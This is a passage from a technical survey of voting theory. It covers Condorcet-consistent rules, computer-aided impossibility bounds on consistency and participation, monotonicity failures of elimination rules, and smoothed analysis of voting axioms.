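They obtained the first half with a SAT solver. Such a program receives a list of constraints on yes-or-no variables, and either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that no such values exist. A voting rule for a limited number of voters is a finite table, so it can be put in this form. There is one variable for each profile P and candidate x, which is true if x wins at P. The constraints are these:

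- At least one candidate wins at each profile.
- If a profile has a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins and the others do not.
- If P splits into two parts with a winner in common, x wins at P exactly when x wins in both parts.

Any values that satisfy the full list for up to n voters define a consistent Condorcet rule for that many voters. If no values satisfy the list, no such rule exists. In principle, then, showing that the list can be satisfied for up to seven voters but not for up to eight establishes the exact bound.

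A "yes" requires satisfying every constraint, but a "no" can be shown with only some of them, because if those conflict, the full list does too. With eight named voters, each either absent or holding one of six rankings, there are 7⁸ profiles, more than five million. Brandt and colleagues gave the solver only the profiles from a shorter proof for anonymous rules, with voters and candidates permuted in every way, and the constraints on these profiles already conflicted. Nobody has turned this result, which does not assume anonymity, into a proof that a person could follow, and the smallest contradictions the researchers extracted involve hundreds or thousands of profiles.

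A "yes" must hold for every profile, but an anonymous rule has only 1,715 profiles with up to seven voters, so checking them all is easy. Brandt and colleagues built a refinement of maximin, a rule that always chooses from among the maximin winners, without relying on a SAT solver. Their rule breaks maximin's ties with points that depend on the whole ranking. For instance, a bac ballot gives 18 points to b and 11 to a, while a bca ballot gives 7 to b and none to c. They found these numbers by integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and a computer check confirmed that the rule is consistent up to seven voters.

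Those points favour some candidates over others, and this is unavoidable. If a Condorcet rule must be anonymous and neutral, the conflict appears with five voters, and the proof is short:

1. One cab voter alone elects c, the Condorcet winner.
2. On abc + bac, c cannot win. Otherwise c would also have to win on abc + bac + cab, where a beats both rivals 2 to 1. Since a and b have symmetric positions in abc + bac, both win.
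3. On the cycle abc + bca + cab, all three win by symmetry.
4. Combining abc + bac with the cycle must therefore elect both a and b. But this is the five-voter profile above, where a is the Condorcet winner and must win alone.

The remaining bound is for a weaker requirement, under which a candidate who wins in both parts must also win in the whole, possibly alongside new winners.

| Requirement on the Condorcet rule | Conflict from | A rule that avoids it below that number |
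|---|---|---|
| Consistency, anonymity and neutrality | 5 voters | Black |
| Consistency | 8 voters | the maximin refinement with uneven points |
| Common winners stay among the winners | 9 voters | the same refinement |

Plain maximin already violates consistency with four voters. It elects a on the single ballot acb and all three candidates on the cycle abc + bca + cab, so consistency requires a to win alone when these ballots are combined. Maximin instead elects both a and c.

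### Which rules are monotone

Suppose x wins and some voters raise x. Under a scoring rule whose points never increase down the ballot, x loses no points and no rival gains any, so x still wins.

Raising x past y on one ballot adds 2 to the margin of x over y and does not change the margins among the other candidates. For rules based on margins, this is enough to determine in most cases whether the rule is monotone.

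- Copeland: x wins or ties at least the same contests as before, and no rival gains a point.
- Maximin: x's worst margin does not fall, and no rival's worst margin rises.
- Kemeny: if x passes k candidates on a ballot, the disagreements of every ranking change by at most k. Rankings with x on top improve by exactly k, so the best of them stays best.
- Black: if x was the Condorcet winner, x still is. Otherwise no rival can become one, and x still has the highest Borda score unless x itself becomes the Condorcet winner, which also elects x.
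- Schulze: a chain from x to y uses one of x's own margins only at its first link, so no such chain gets weaker. A chain from y back to x uses a margin over x only at its last link, so none gets stronger. Schulze (2019) put the property into the title of his paper, *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method*.

The argument for ranked pairs is longer, and this version ignores ties. If x wins, the rule has locked no win over x. Any locked cycle through x would have to include such a win, so all of x's own wins lock, and x doesn't affect which wins among the other candidates lock. The rule skipped each win of some y over x because a chain of larger locked wins already led from x to y. After voters raise x, that chain still locks, because x's wins are at least as large as before and the wins among the other candidates have not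 changed. The win of y over x is no larger than before, so the rule still considers it after the chain and skips it again.

Condorcet rules can be monotone in the classical sense, although Woodall shows that Condorcet's principle conflicts with many of his nine forms of monotonicity.

### Why elimination rules fail

Smith also studied rules that repeatedly apply a point system and eliminate candidates. He showed that these rules are neither monotone nor consistent (he called consistency "separability"), though they satisfy very weak versions of both.

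With three candidates, we can rescale any ordered points to (1, t, 0), with t between 0 and 1, without changing who comes last. STV has t = 0, and Baldwin, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, has t = ½. With t = 1, the rule removes the candidate with the most last places. A single pair of profiles with 25 voters is a counterexample for every t in this range.

| Ranking | Before | After |
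|---|---|---|
| abc | 7 | 9 |
| acb | 3 | 3 |
| bac | 2 | 0 |
| bca | 6 | 6 |
| cab | 5 | 7 |
| cba | 2 | 0 |

Four voters raise a by one place. Two change bac to abc, and two change cba to cab. The first-round points are as follows.

| Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 + 7t | 12 + 7t |
| b | 8 + 9t | 6 + 9t |
| c | 7 + 9t | 7 + 9t |

Before the change, c is last for every t from 0 to 1, so the rule removes c, and a beats b by 15 to 10. After the change, b is last for every t, so the rule removes b, and c beats a by 13 to 12. As in the seventeen-voter election, the extra support changed only a's opponent in the last round.

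The example extends to any number of candidates. If the additional ones are at the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order, the rule removes them before it reaches a, b and c. The example also works for Coombs' rule, which removes the candidate with the most last places but stops as soon as someone has a majority of first places, because a never has more than 12 of the 25 first places. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010), in *Homogeneity and Monotonicity of Distance-Rationalizable Voting Rules*, note that France's plurality run-off, in which the top two candidates meet in a second round, is not monotone either. With three candidates, it is the same as STV.

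Unlike Baldwin, Nanson can remove several candidates in one round, dropping everyone whose Borda score is at or below the average. Both are Condorcet rules. A candidate's Borda score is above average exactly when their margins sum to a positive number, and a Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so neither rule ever removes one. The University of Melbourne has used these rules, as did Marquette, Michigan, which repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the counting was complicated.

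On the 25 ballots, Nanson removes b and c together both before and after the change, so a wins both times. With three candidates and no ties, Nanson elects the maximin winner and is therefore monotone, as maximin is. Monotonicity can fail only with a fourth candidate, as on these 14 ballots.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abcd |
| 2 | bacd |
| 2 | bcad |
| 1 | dbca |
| 4 | dcab |
| 1 | cdab |

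The sums of margins are 4 for a, 2 for b, 2 for c and −8 for d, so Nanson removes d. The sums for a, b and c are then 2, 0 and −2, so Nanson removes b and c, and a wins. If the two bacd voters raise a to the top, a's initial sum rises to 8 and b's falls to −2. Nanson then removes b together with d, and c beats a by 8 to 6. Baldwin also elects a on the original ballots and c on the changed ones.

What these rules offer in return, according to *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012), is somewhat greater resistance to strategic voting.

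### Consistency one round at a time

Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, study how much of consistency survives when a rule applies Borda scores round by round. They prove that no rule in a broad class that includes Baldwin and Nanson is fully consistent. Their example combines two electorates:

- Twelve voters, four each with bac, cba and acb, have a majority cycle and equal Borda scores, so all three candidates tie.
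- Six voters, three with abc, one with cab and two with bca, put c last. The rule removes c, and a beats b by 4 to 2.

In the union, c is again last, so the rule removes it. The twelve voters favour b over a by 8 to 4, so b beats a by 10 to 8 overall. Their ballots have no effect on the Borda scores of the three candidates, but they decide the winner once only two remain.

Goto and Nakada therefore restrict the axiom to the current round and call the result Bottom Consistency. If two electorates would both remove a candidate now, their union must remove that candidate too. If they would remove exactly the same candidates, the union must remove exactly those. An electorate in which all candidates tie has no effect on who is removed now. In 1974, Young characterised Borda by neutrality, consistency, cancellation (if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all candidates win) and faithfulness (a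 lone voter's favourite wins). Goto and Nakada weaken Young's axioms in this way and obtain a family of round-by-round Borda rules, all of which are Condorcet rules even though Condorcet winners do not appear in any axiom.

### How the three axioms relate

Consistency and faithfulness together imply a weak form of participation, in which adding a voter who ranks a winner first cannot unseat that winner. Suppose x is among the winners at P and a new voter ranks x first. By faithfulness, the new voter alone elects only x. So x is the only common winner of the two groups, and by consistency x wins alone when the voter joins P. The result can fail without faithfulness. The rule with points (0, 0, 1) is consistent, but a voter who ranks the winner first gives a point to their last choice, which can unseat the winner.

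This property is known as positive involvement. For resolute rules it also follows from participation, since a new voter whose first choice is already winning can only be made worse off by a change of winner. It is much weaker than consistency. Maximin satisfies it for any number of candidates, because the new voter adds 1 to every margin of x and at most 1 to any rival's worst margin.

Baldwin does not satisfy it. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two voters have each of the rankings acb, bac and cba, and all three candidates tie. When a voter with ranking cab joins, b has the lowest Borda score and drops out. Then a beats c by 4 to 3, so c loses after gaining a first-place vote.

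No stronger implication holds in general, as the following rules show. The two with unusual points are artificial.

| Rule | Consistency | Monotonicity | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto | yes | yes | yes |
| Points (3, 0, 2) | yes | no | no |
| Plurality with special bac ballots | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin, three candidates | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin, four or more candidates | no | yes | no |
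| STV | no | no | no |

The entries for maximin assume a fixed order for breaking ties. Maximin fails participation with four or more candidates, as does every Condorcet rule by Moulin's theorem.

The scoring rule that gives 3 points to a voter's first choice, 0 to the second and 2 to the third is consistent and faithful, but it violates monotonicity and participation. With two bac ballots and one cab ballot, b wins with 8 points, against 7 for c and 0 for a. If the cab voter raises b and votes cba, b falls to 6 points and c wins with 7. If an abc voter joins the original three instead, c wins 9 to 8, although the new voter prefers b to c.

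The remaining artificial rule gives one point to each voter's first choice, except that a bac ballot gives two points each to b and a. The rule is consistent because points add across ballots, and it satisfies participation because no ballot gives more points to a candidate than to someone ranked higher. But it violates monotonicity. On two bac, one acb and four cba ballots, a wins with 5 points against 4 each for b and c. If the two bac voters raise a to the top, their ballots become abc and give a only one point each, so a drops to 3 points and c wins with 4.

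This rule depends on treating candidates differently. By Young's theorem, a rule that is anonymous, neutral, continuous and consistent is a scoring rule. For scoring rules, monotonicity and participation are each equivalent to the points never increasing down the ballot, so such a rule satisfies both axioms or neither.

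## Worst-case results on participation

In 1983 Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams noticed that under STV two people could cause their least favourite candidate to win by turning out and voting sincerely. They called this the no-show paradox. Peters reproduces their example in his doctoral thesis.

| | Two abc voters stay home | They vote |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 417 | 419 |
| acb | 82 | 82 |
| bac | 143 | 143 |
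| bca | 357 | 357 |
| cab | 285 | 285 |
| cba | 324 | 324 |
| First places for a, b, c | 499, 500, 609 | 501, 500, 609 |
| First out | a | b |
| Last round | b beats c, 917–691 | c beats a, 966–644 |

With the two extra ballots, b is eliminated instead of a, and a then loses to c. In both electorates b is the Condorcet winner, beating a by about forty votes and c by more than two hundred, so every Condorcet rule elects b whether or not the two voters turn out. Condorcet rules also have a no-show paradox, but it occurs in other elections.

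### Why scoring rules are immune

A scoring rule satisfies participation if its points never increase down the ballot and ties are broken by a fixed order of the candidates. Suppose x wins, and then a new voter who ranks x above y joins. Before the new ballot, x either had more points than y or tied with y and came before y in the fixed order. The new ballot gives x at least as many points as y, so x still beats y. The new voter therefore cannot cause a candidate they like less than x to win, which is what participation requires.

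The proof also covers groups whose members rank the candidates differently. If a group's abstention changes the winner from y to x and every member ranks x above y, then their ballots together give x at least as many points as y. Since x was ahead of y without them, x would also have been ahead with them, so y could not have won.

The tie-breaking order has to be fixed. Suppose veto breaks ties alphabetically when the number of voters is even and in reverse alphabetical order when it is odd. With the ballots abc and bac, a and b tie with two points each, and a wins. If a third voter casts abc, a and b each gain a point and remain tied, but b now wins. The third voter prefers a to b, so they would have done better by not voting.

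### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988) that no resolute Condorcet rule satisfies participation when there are four or more candidates.

The Condorcet criterion conflicts with participation less obviously than with consistency. If x is the Condorcet winner and a voter who ranks x above y joins, the margin of x over y goes up, so y cannot become the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet rule can therefore fail participation only if the electorate before or after the voter joins has no Condorcet winner. The criterion does not restrict the choice in such electorates, but Moulin showed that no way of making these choices satisfies participation in general.

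His proof used 25 voters. Keyvan Kardel reduced this to 21 in a 2014 master's thesis, and *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced it to 12. The version below is from Peters's thesis. It adds and removes blocs of voters with identical rankings, since participation for single voters implies the same condition for blocs. When a bloc joins, its members must find the new winner at least as good as the old one, and when it leaves, they must find the new winner no better.

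Suppose, then, that some resolute Condorcet rule satisfies participation, and start from ten ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | abdc |
| 3 | bdca |
| 3 | cabd |
| 2 | dcab |

Here a beats b by 7 to 3, b beats d by 8 to 2, d beats c by 7 to 3 and c beats a by 8 to 2. The other two contests are ties, so there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose first that the rule elects a or b.

1. Two voters with abcd join. They rank both a and b above c and d, so the winner among the twelve voters must again be a or b.
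2. Suppose it is a. Let the three bdca voters leave. They rank a last, and since leaving cannot help them, a must still win. The nine remaining ballots are 2 abcd, 2 abdc, 3 cabd and 2 dcab, on which c beats each rival by 5 to 4. The rule has to elect c, a contradiction.
3. Suppose instead that it is b. Let the two dcab voters leave. They rank b last, so b must still win. Now let the three cabd voters leave. Only d is below b on their ballots, so the winner must be b or d. But the seven remaining ballots are 2 abcd, 2 abdc and 3 bdca. Candidate a is first on four of them and is the Condorcet winner, another contradiction.

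So the rule must elect c or d from the ten ballots. Swapping a with d and b with c gives the same ten ballots, so the same argument with the names swapped rules out c and d. After two dcba voters join, the winner must still be c or d. If it is d, then d must still win after the three cabd voters leave, although b now beats everyone by 5 to 4. If it is c, then c must still win after the two abdc voters leave, and c or a must win after the three bdca voters also leave, although d is first on four of the seven remaining ballots. Every possible winner from the ten ballots therefore leads to a contradiction.

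The theorem extends to more than four candidates by placing the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot. The proof still works as long as none of them ever wins, and participation guarantees this. A lone voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so no bottom candidate wins with one voter. Suppose a bottom candidate z wins with more voters. If any voter leaves, participation requires the new winner to be z or someone that voter ranks lower, who is also a bottom candidate. Removing voters until one remains would therefore leave a bottom candidate winning with one voter, which is a contradiction.

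The theorem does not show which of these steps fails for a particular rule. For maximin, a smaller example from Brandt, Geist and Peters shows exactly where the failure occurs. One voter ranks the alternatives abdc, two rank them bdca, two cabd and one dcab. The worst margins are −4 for a, −2 for b, −2 for c and −4 for d, so b and c tie. If the tie-breaker picks b and an abcd voter joins, the worst margins become −3, −3, −1 and −5, and c wins, although the new voter prefers b. If the tie-breaker picks c and a dcba voter joins, b wins, although the new voter prefers c. Seven voters are therefore enough for maximin to violate participation, however it breaks ties.

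Kemeny can violate participation with only four voters. On the ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, all four candidates tie by symmetry. The tie-breaker's pick is the last choice of one voter, who would do better by abstaining. For instance, if it picks a and the bcda voter abstains, dabc becomes the only best ranking and d wins.

### Eleven voters, and rules with several winners

With four candidates, twelve is the smallest number of voters for which no Condorcet rule satisfies participation. Brandt, Geist and Peters established this with the same kind of solver as in the work on consistency. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so they could not list every profile, which would have taken more than 400 billion variables for seven voters alone. They first searched only rules that depend on nothing but the pairwise majority margins, and found a rule that works for up to eleven voters and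 an impossibility for twelve. The profiles in that impossibility proof used only ten of the 24 rankings and always contained the same four kinds of ballot. The researchers then searched profiles of that form without restricting the rules, and found a proof that covers all Condorcet rules.

The eleven-voter rule is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible set of margins, and no shorter description is known. It picks one of the maximin winners in 99.8% of the entries and agrees with maximin under alphabetical tie-breaking in 95%. Some of this agreement is automatic, because about 80% of the entries have a Condorcet winner, which both rules must elect. Maximin sometimes elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, but this rule never does. A committee of eleven choosing among four options can use it to satisfy both Condorcet consistency and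 participation. It is unknown whether any rule does so for eleven voters and five options, because five candidates have 120 possible rankings, which makes the search too large.

Participation is slightly easier to satisfy when a rule can return several winners. It then depends on whether voters are optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, or pessimists, who judge it by its worst.

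| Requirement on a Condorcet rule, four candidates | Possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| One winner, always a maximin winner | 6 | 7 |
| One winner, always a Kemeny winner | 3 | 4 |
| Several winners, optimists | 16 | 17 |
| Several winners, pessimists | 13 | 14 |
| Several winners, optimists and pessimists | 11 | 12 |
| A lottery over candidates | 11 | 12 |

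The 17-voter proof for optimists begins with the same ten ballots and the same two abcd voters, after which a or b must be among the winners. If a wins, three acbd voters join. Their first choice was already winning, so a must still win, but c is now the Condorcet winner. If b wins, five bacd voters join, and a becomes the Condorcet winner. Every step adds voters, whereas the proof for pessimists removes them. The proof for a single winner can do both, so 12 voters are enough. An earlier result for pessimists, by Jimeno, Pérez and García, needed at least five candidates, 971 voters and an extra axiom.

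In the lottery version, a voter must find the lottery that results from joining at least as good as the one without them, under every utility function that fits their ranking. However, Condorcet rules avoid the paradox if voters may find some pairs of sets or lotteries incomparable and object only to a clearly worse outcome.

A related theorem concerns voters who submit their ranking in reverse. If a rule satisfies participation, this never helps them. Withdrawing a sincere ballot cannot improve the result for the voter, and adding the reversed ballot cannot make the result worse by the reversed ranking, so it cannot make it better by the true one. Immunity to reversal is weaker than participation, but Condorcet rules still violate it. Peters shows that some voter can gain by a complete reversal when the number of voters is odd and at least 15, or even and at least 24. Sanver and Zwicker's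 original proof used 702 voters.

### Three candidates

The conflict disappears with three candidates, where Moulin proved that maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation. Suppose x wins and a voter who ranks x above y joins. With only three candidates, that voter must rank x first or y last.

- If x is first, every margin of x rises by 1, so x's worst margin rises by 1. The worst margin of y rises by at most 1.
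- If y is last, every margin of y falls by 1, so y's worst margin falls by 1. The worst margin of x falls by at most 1.

Either way, y does not overtake x. But on a ballot with four places, x can be second and y third. This caused the failure in the six-voter example, where the abcd voter lowered b's worst margin (against a) and raised c's (against d).

Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze always agree with maximin on three candidates, so they share the exemption if they break ties in the same way. Almost no other Condorcet rule does, because Brandt, Dong and Peters proved that every homogeneous Condorcet rule that satisfies participation always selects a maximin winner. A rule is homogeneous if copying the whole electorate leaves the result unchanged. An example with nine ballots, 4 abc, 2 bca and 3 cab, illustrates the argument for a resolute rule. Candidate a beats b by a margin of 5, b beats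 c by 3 and c beats a by 1, so maximin elects a.

The rule cannot elect b without violating participation. If it elected b, two voters with the ranking bac could join, and a would then beat b by 3 and c by 1. The rule would have to elect a, so the two new voters would lose their first choice by voting.

Suppose the rule elects c. By homogeneity, it also elects c on two copies of the nine ballots, where the margins are 10, 6 and 2. If three bca voters join, the margins become 7, 9 and 5. These voters rank a last and c was winning, so by participation the winner must now be b or c. If it is b, adding six bac voters makes a the Condorcet winner. If it is c, adding eight cba voters makes b the Condorcet winner. In both cases, the added voters make their first choice lose, which violates participation. So the rule must elect a.

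The theorem excludes Copeland with alphabetical tie-breaking, for example, since it elects a in every three-way majority cycle, even when a has the worst margin. Black fails participation with eight ballots, 4 abc, 3 bca and 1 cab. Candidate a beats b by 5 to 3 and ties with c, so there is no Condorcet winner, and b wins with 10 Borda points to 9 for a and 5 for c. When a bac voter joins, a beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and wins instead of b, the new voter's first choice. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) lists more Condorcet rules that fail participation on three candidates, including those that use plurality or STV when there is no Condorcet winner.

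### Positive and negative involvement

Black's failure is especially bad because the new voter ranked b first, so Black violates even positive involvement. Its counterpart, negative involvement, requires that a new voter who ranks a losing candidate last not make that candidate win. Fishburn and Brams's example violates negative involvement, and Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, point out that "no-show paradox" originally referred only to such violations. Moulin widened the term to cover every failure of participation. Pérez later called violations of either kind of involvement strong no-show paradoxes.

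For resolute rules, participation implies both properties. With three candidates, the two properties together also imply participation, again because a ballot that ranks x above y has x first or y last. With four or more candidates, together they are weaker than participation, and some Condorcet rules satisfy them.

| Rule | Positive involvement | Negative involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto | yes | yes |
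| Maximin | yes | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes |
| Young's Condorcet rule | no | yes |
| STV | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Black | no | no |

Young's Condorcet rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest ballots removed to become a Condorcet winner. Pérez found that, among the common Condorcet rules, only Young's rule and maximin avoid the strong paradoxes. But Holliday (2026) notes in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* that Young's rule avoids only the negative kind.

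STV passes the positive test because adding a ballot that ranks the winner x first changes no other candidate's count while x is in the race. The other candidates are eliminated in the same order as before, and x wins again.

Split Cycle, a newer rule due to Holliday and Pacuit, is close to Schulze, but it uses only the direct margin of y over x where Schulze uses the strongest chain from y to x. A new voter who ranks x first lowers that direct margin by 1 and weakens any chain from x by at most 1, so an undefeated x stays undefeated under Split Cycle. But the same voter can strengthen a chain from y to x through other candidates, so x can lose under Schulze.

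Moulin and Pérez showed that the step with the bac voters in the three-candidate proof works for any number of candidates. Suppose y beats x by more than anyone beats y. Then a Condorcet rule with positive involvement cannot elect x. If it did, adding the right number of voters who rank x first and y second would make y the Condorcet winner, but positive involvement requires x to keep winning. The candidates not ruled out this way form what Holliday calls the defensible set.

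Holliday uses it to show what positive involvement costs. No rule that may return several winners satisfies all four of the following:

- It elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser.
- It satisfies positive involvement.
- One additional voter is always enough to turn any tied winner into the only winner (resolvability).

The proof starts from 219 ballots over five candidates on which only a can win, and then adds and removes blocs of voters with a common first choice. Adding 26 voters who rank a first keeps a among the winners, and at most one further voter makes a the only winner. The proof then removes seven voters who rank d first. If d won without them, d would also have to win with them, but only a does. So d cannot win, which leaves b as the only possible winner in the defensible set. A second round of additions and removals leads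 to a profile where only d is defensible, but positive involvement has already ruled d out. The argument still works if ten or a thousand extra voters are allowed to break a tie, since one can multiply every bloc by the same number.

Any three of the four conditions are compatible. Borda violates only the Condorcet winner criterion, ranked pairs only positive involvement, and Split Cycle only resolvability, so it leaves more ties unbroken. Maximin violates only the Condorcet loser criterion, though if ballots cannot contain ties it also needs a refinement that compares second-worst margins. Maximin can elect a Condorcet loser with just nine voters. Suppose three voters have the order abc, three bca and three cab, and d is added at the top of four ballots and the bottom of five. Candidate d loses to each of the others by 5 to 4, but a, b and c each lose a contest by 6 to 3, so maximin elects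 d.

### A reason against Condorcet rules, or a price worth paying

Participation seems a very modest requirement where voting is voluntary, and Brandt, Geist and Peters call its appeal there evident. Under a rule that violates it, a sincere voter can get a worse outcome by voting than by staying home. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a seat-allocation procedure with a related defect, under which a party could lose a seat by gaining votes. The court did not accept the defence that nobody could predict or plan the effect. Applying the same reasoning to single-winner elections gives an argument for scoring rules, which satisfy both participation and consistency.

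The argument does not favour STV over Condorcet rules, though. STV also fails participation, and it can do so even when the same candidate is the Condorcet winner before and after the extra voters arrive, as in the 1983 example. Condorcet rules fail only when at least one of these two electorates has no Condorcet winner. Scoring rules always satisfy participation, but they sometimes reject a Condorcet winner, which many theorists consider the worse fault.

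Holliday and Pacuit question the axiom itself. A voter who ranks x above y may still rank other candidates above x, and so help x's most dangerous rival. Participation requires that this hurt x no more than it hurts y, and it is unclear why that should hold when there is a majority cycle. In the six-voter example, the abcd voter strengthened the case against b by widening b's loss to a. Their objection does not apply when a voter ranks x first, since that ballot supports x against everyone. On this view, positive involvement is the part of participation worth insisting on. Moulin's theorem is then not an argument against Condorcet rules in general, but positive involvement is a reason to prefer maximin or Split Cycle to ranked pairs, Schulze or Black.

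*Split Cycle* (2020) argues that a candidate should not lose because of more support, even if everyone votes sincerely. This argument does not depend on strategic abstention, and the paper concedes that every reasonable rule rewards some kind of strategic voting. To profit from staying home, voters would have to know the other ballots rather precisely, and under some rules a voter whose favourite would win without them can always keep that favourite winning by changing the lower places on their ballot.

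Holliday and Pacuit describe two ways to react when a rule fails such an axiom. The first treats the failure as serious only if it happens often enough. Moulin's theorem then settles little, because it proves that a bad profile exists but not how likely one is. The second takes even a single failure as a sign that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its choices even at profiles with no visible failure. On this second view, a low failure rate is welcome but does not correct the mistaken principle.

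## The smoothed model: adversarial preferences with random noise

The probability of a failure depends on how the ballots are generated. Most earlier work assumed a single distribution, usually Impartial Culture, in which every voter draws a ranking uniformly and independently. Critics have long called Impartial Culture unrealistic. In the smoothed model, an adversary chooses the preferences and random noise is then added to them, so the model does not assume a single distribution.

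### From the simplex algorithm to voting

The idea comes from the study of algorithms. The simplex algorithm solves linear programs, which ask for the largest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. On specially built inputs its running time grows exponentially, yet it is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the gap by assuming that real inputs are noisy versions of some true quantity. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, sets their measure beside the two older ones:

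- The worst-case running time is the largest T(x) over all inputs x.
- The average-case running time is the expected T(x) when x comes from a fixed distribution.
- The smoothed running time is the largest value, over all x, of the expected T(x + ε), where ε is random noise.

If an algorithm has a few slow inputs scattered among fast ones, noise almost always moves a slow input to a fast one nearby, so the smoothed running time is low. Noise does not help when the slow inputs fill a whole region. Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe (2020), in *Towards Reality*, compare scattered slow inputs to islands that rise steeply from an ocean of easy inputs.

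In 2020, Baumeister and colleagues and, independently, Xia proposed applying the method to voting. Baumeister and colleagues were mainly interested in computation, such as how hard it is to find a successful manipulation of an election. They suggested that the same noise models could show how much voting paradoxes matter in practice, but they proved no theorems about this. They added noise because voters change their minds for psychological and emotional reasons, so the profile is uncertain even with good forecasts. They also suggested models in which each voter has some chance of not turning up. Xia defined a model for axioms and paradoxes and proved the first results in it.

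### Xia's model

Let Π be a set of probability distributions over the m! rankings. The adversary gives each voter j a distribution πⱼ from Π, and may give different voters different ones. Each voter then draws a ballot from their own distribution, independently of the others. The smoothed satisfaction of an axiom X under a rule r, with n voters, is

the minimum, over all choices of π₁, …, πₙ from Π, of the probability that X(r, P) = 1.

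The adversary knows the rule and the axiom but has to choose the voters' distributions before the random draws. The noise has to be independent across voters, but their underlying preferences can be correlated in any way, because the adversary can coordinate the distributions, for instance by giving everyone in one region the same one.

Xia's 2021 paper on axioms has a small example with three candidates and two distributions.

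| | abc | acb | bca | cba | bac | cab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π¹ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| π² | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A voter with π¹ leans towards a, and a voter with π² leans towards b. Suppose there are two voters, and the adversary gives π² to the first and π¹ to the second. They can cast one abc ballot and one bca ballot in two ways. The first voter casts abc and the second bca with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. The first casts bca and the second abc with probability 3/8 × 1/4 = 6/64. The probability of a profile with one ballot of each kind is therefore 7/64.

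Swapping the two voters' distributions gives the same total, so if the rule ignores who cast which ballot, the adversary only has to decide how many voters get π¹. The same histogram has probability 4/64 if both voters have π¹, and 6/64 if both have π².

For each choice the adversary can make, we add up these probabilities over all the profiles where the rule meets the requirement. The smoothed satisfaction is the lowest total. For example, Flanigan and colleagues use the name resolvability for the requirement that a rule return a single winner. With two voters, plurality meets it exactly when both have the same first choice. Under π¹ the first choice is a, b or c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and under π² with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If both voters have the same distribution, they agree with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. If they have different ones, they agree with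 probability 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 5/16. The smoothed satisfaction is therefore 5/16, which the adversary achieves by giving the two voters different distributions.

With two voters, plurality's smoothed satisfaction of the Condorcet criterion is 1, because a Condorcet winner must be ranked first on both ballots and therefore wins.

### Why the average distribution matters

As the number of voters n grows, the histogram gets closer to the average of the voters' distributions, usually at a distance of order 1/√n. In a large election the adversary in effect chooses this average, which can be a distribution that no single voter has.

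In the same example, if all voters have π¹, a gets about half of the first places and beats each rival with about 5/8 of the votes, so plurality satisfies the Condorcet criterion except with exponentially small probability. The same is true with b in place of a if all voters have π².

Now suppose half of the voters have π¹ and half have π². On average, a and b each have 3/8 of the first places and tie head to head, while b beats c. Chance decides both who leads in first places and who wins between a and b, and the two can come apart, because the cab and cba ballots count only in the head-to-head contest. If a has slightly more first places than b, but cba ballots outnumber cab ballots by more than that lead, then b is the Condorcet winner and plurality elects a. In large electorates this happens more than 8% of the time, and the figure does not shrink as n grows. (Xia instead locates a failure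 at a mix of three parts π¹ to one part π². With the probabilities in the table, a beats b there by 18/32 to 14/32 and also leads in first places, so plurality passes.)

All the averages that the adversary can form from Π make up the convex hull of Π, which in this example is the line segment between π¹ and π². Xia's theorems turn questions about probability into questions about which points the convex hull contains. The theorems require two conditions on Π.

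The first condition, strict positivity, requires some ε > 0 such that every distribution in Π gives every ranking probability at least ε. In the example, ε is 1/8. Without this condition, Π could contain distributions that put all their weight on one ranking. The adversary could then dictate every ballot, and the model would reduce to worst-case analysis.

The other condition is that Π is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. Suppose two candidates compete and the adversary may give voters any coin whose probability of heads is above 50% and at most 60%. Any fixed coin in this range makes an exact tie exponentially unlikely as n grows, but for each n the adversary can pick a coin so close to fair that the probability of a tie is still about 0.8/√n. If the range is instead 51% to 60%, which is closed, every coin is at least one percentage point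 from fair, and ties become exponentially rare whatever the adversary does.

### Starting from a profile

The model of Flanigan and colleagues is closer to Spielman and Teng's. An adversary chooses a starting profile, and a random permutation then reorders the positions on each ballot. For example, swapping the top two positions turns abc into bac and cab into acb. Each voter's permutation is drawn independently from the same noise family, with a noise level φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 the ballots don't change, at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely, and in between the probability of each permutation varies continuously with φ.

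They define two verdicts, each with a bound f that shrinks to 0 as the number of voters grows.

- A rule smoothed-satisfies an axiom at rate f(n, φ) if, for every n and every φ > 0, the probability of failure after noise is at most f(n, φ). This has to hold for every starting profile of n voters and every noise level from φ up to 1.
- A rule smoothed-violates an axiom at rate f(n) if there are a starting profile of n voters and a level φ > 0 with the following property. For any number z of copies of the profile, and any noise level from 0 to φ, the probability of failure is at least 1 − f(zn).

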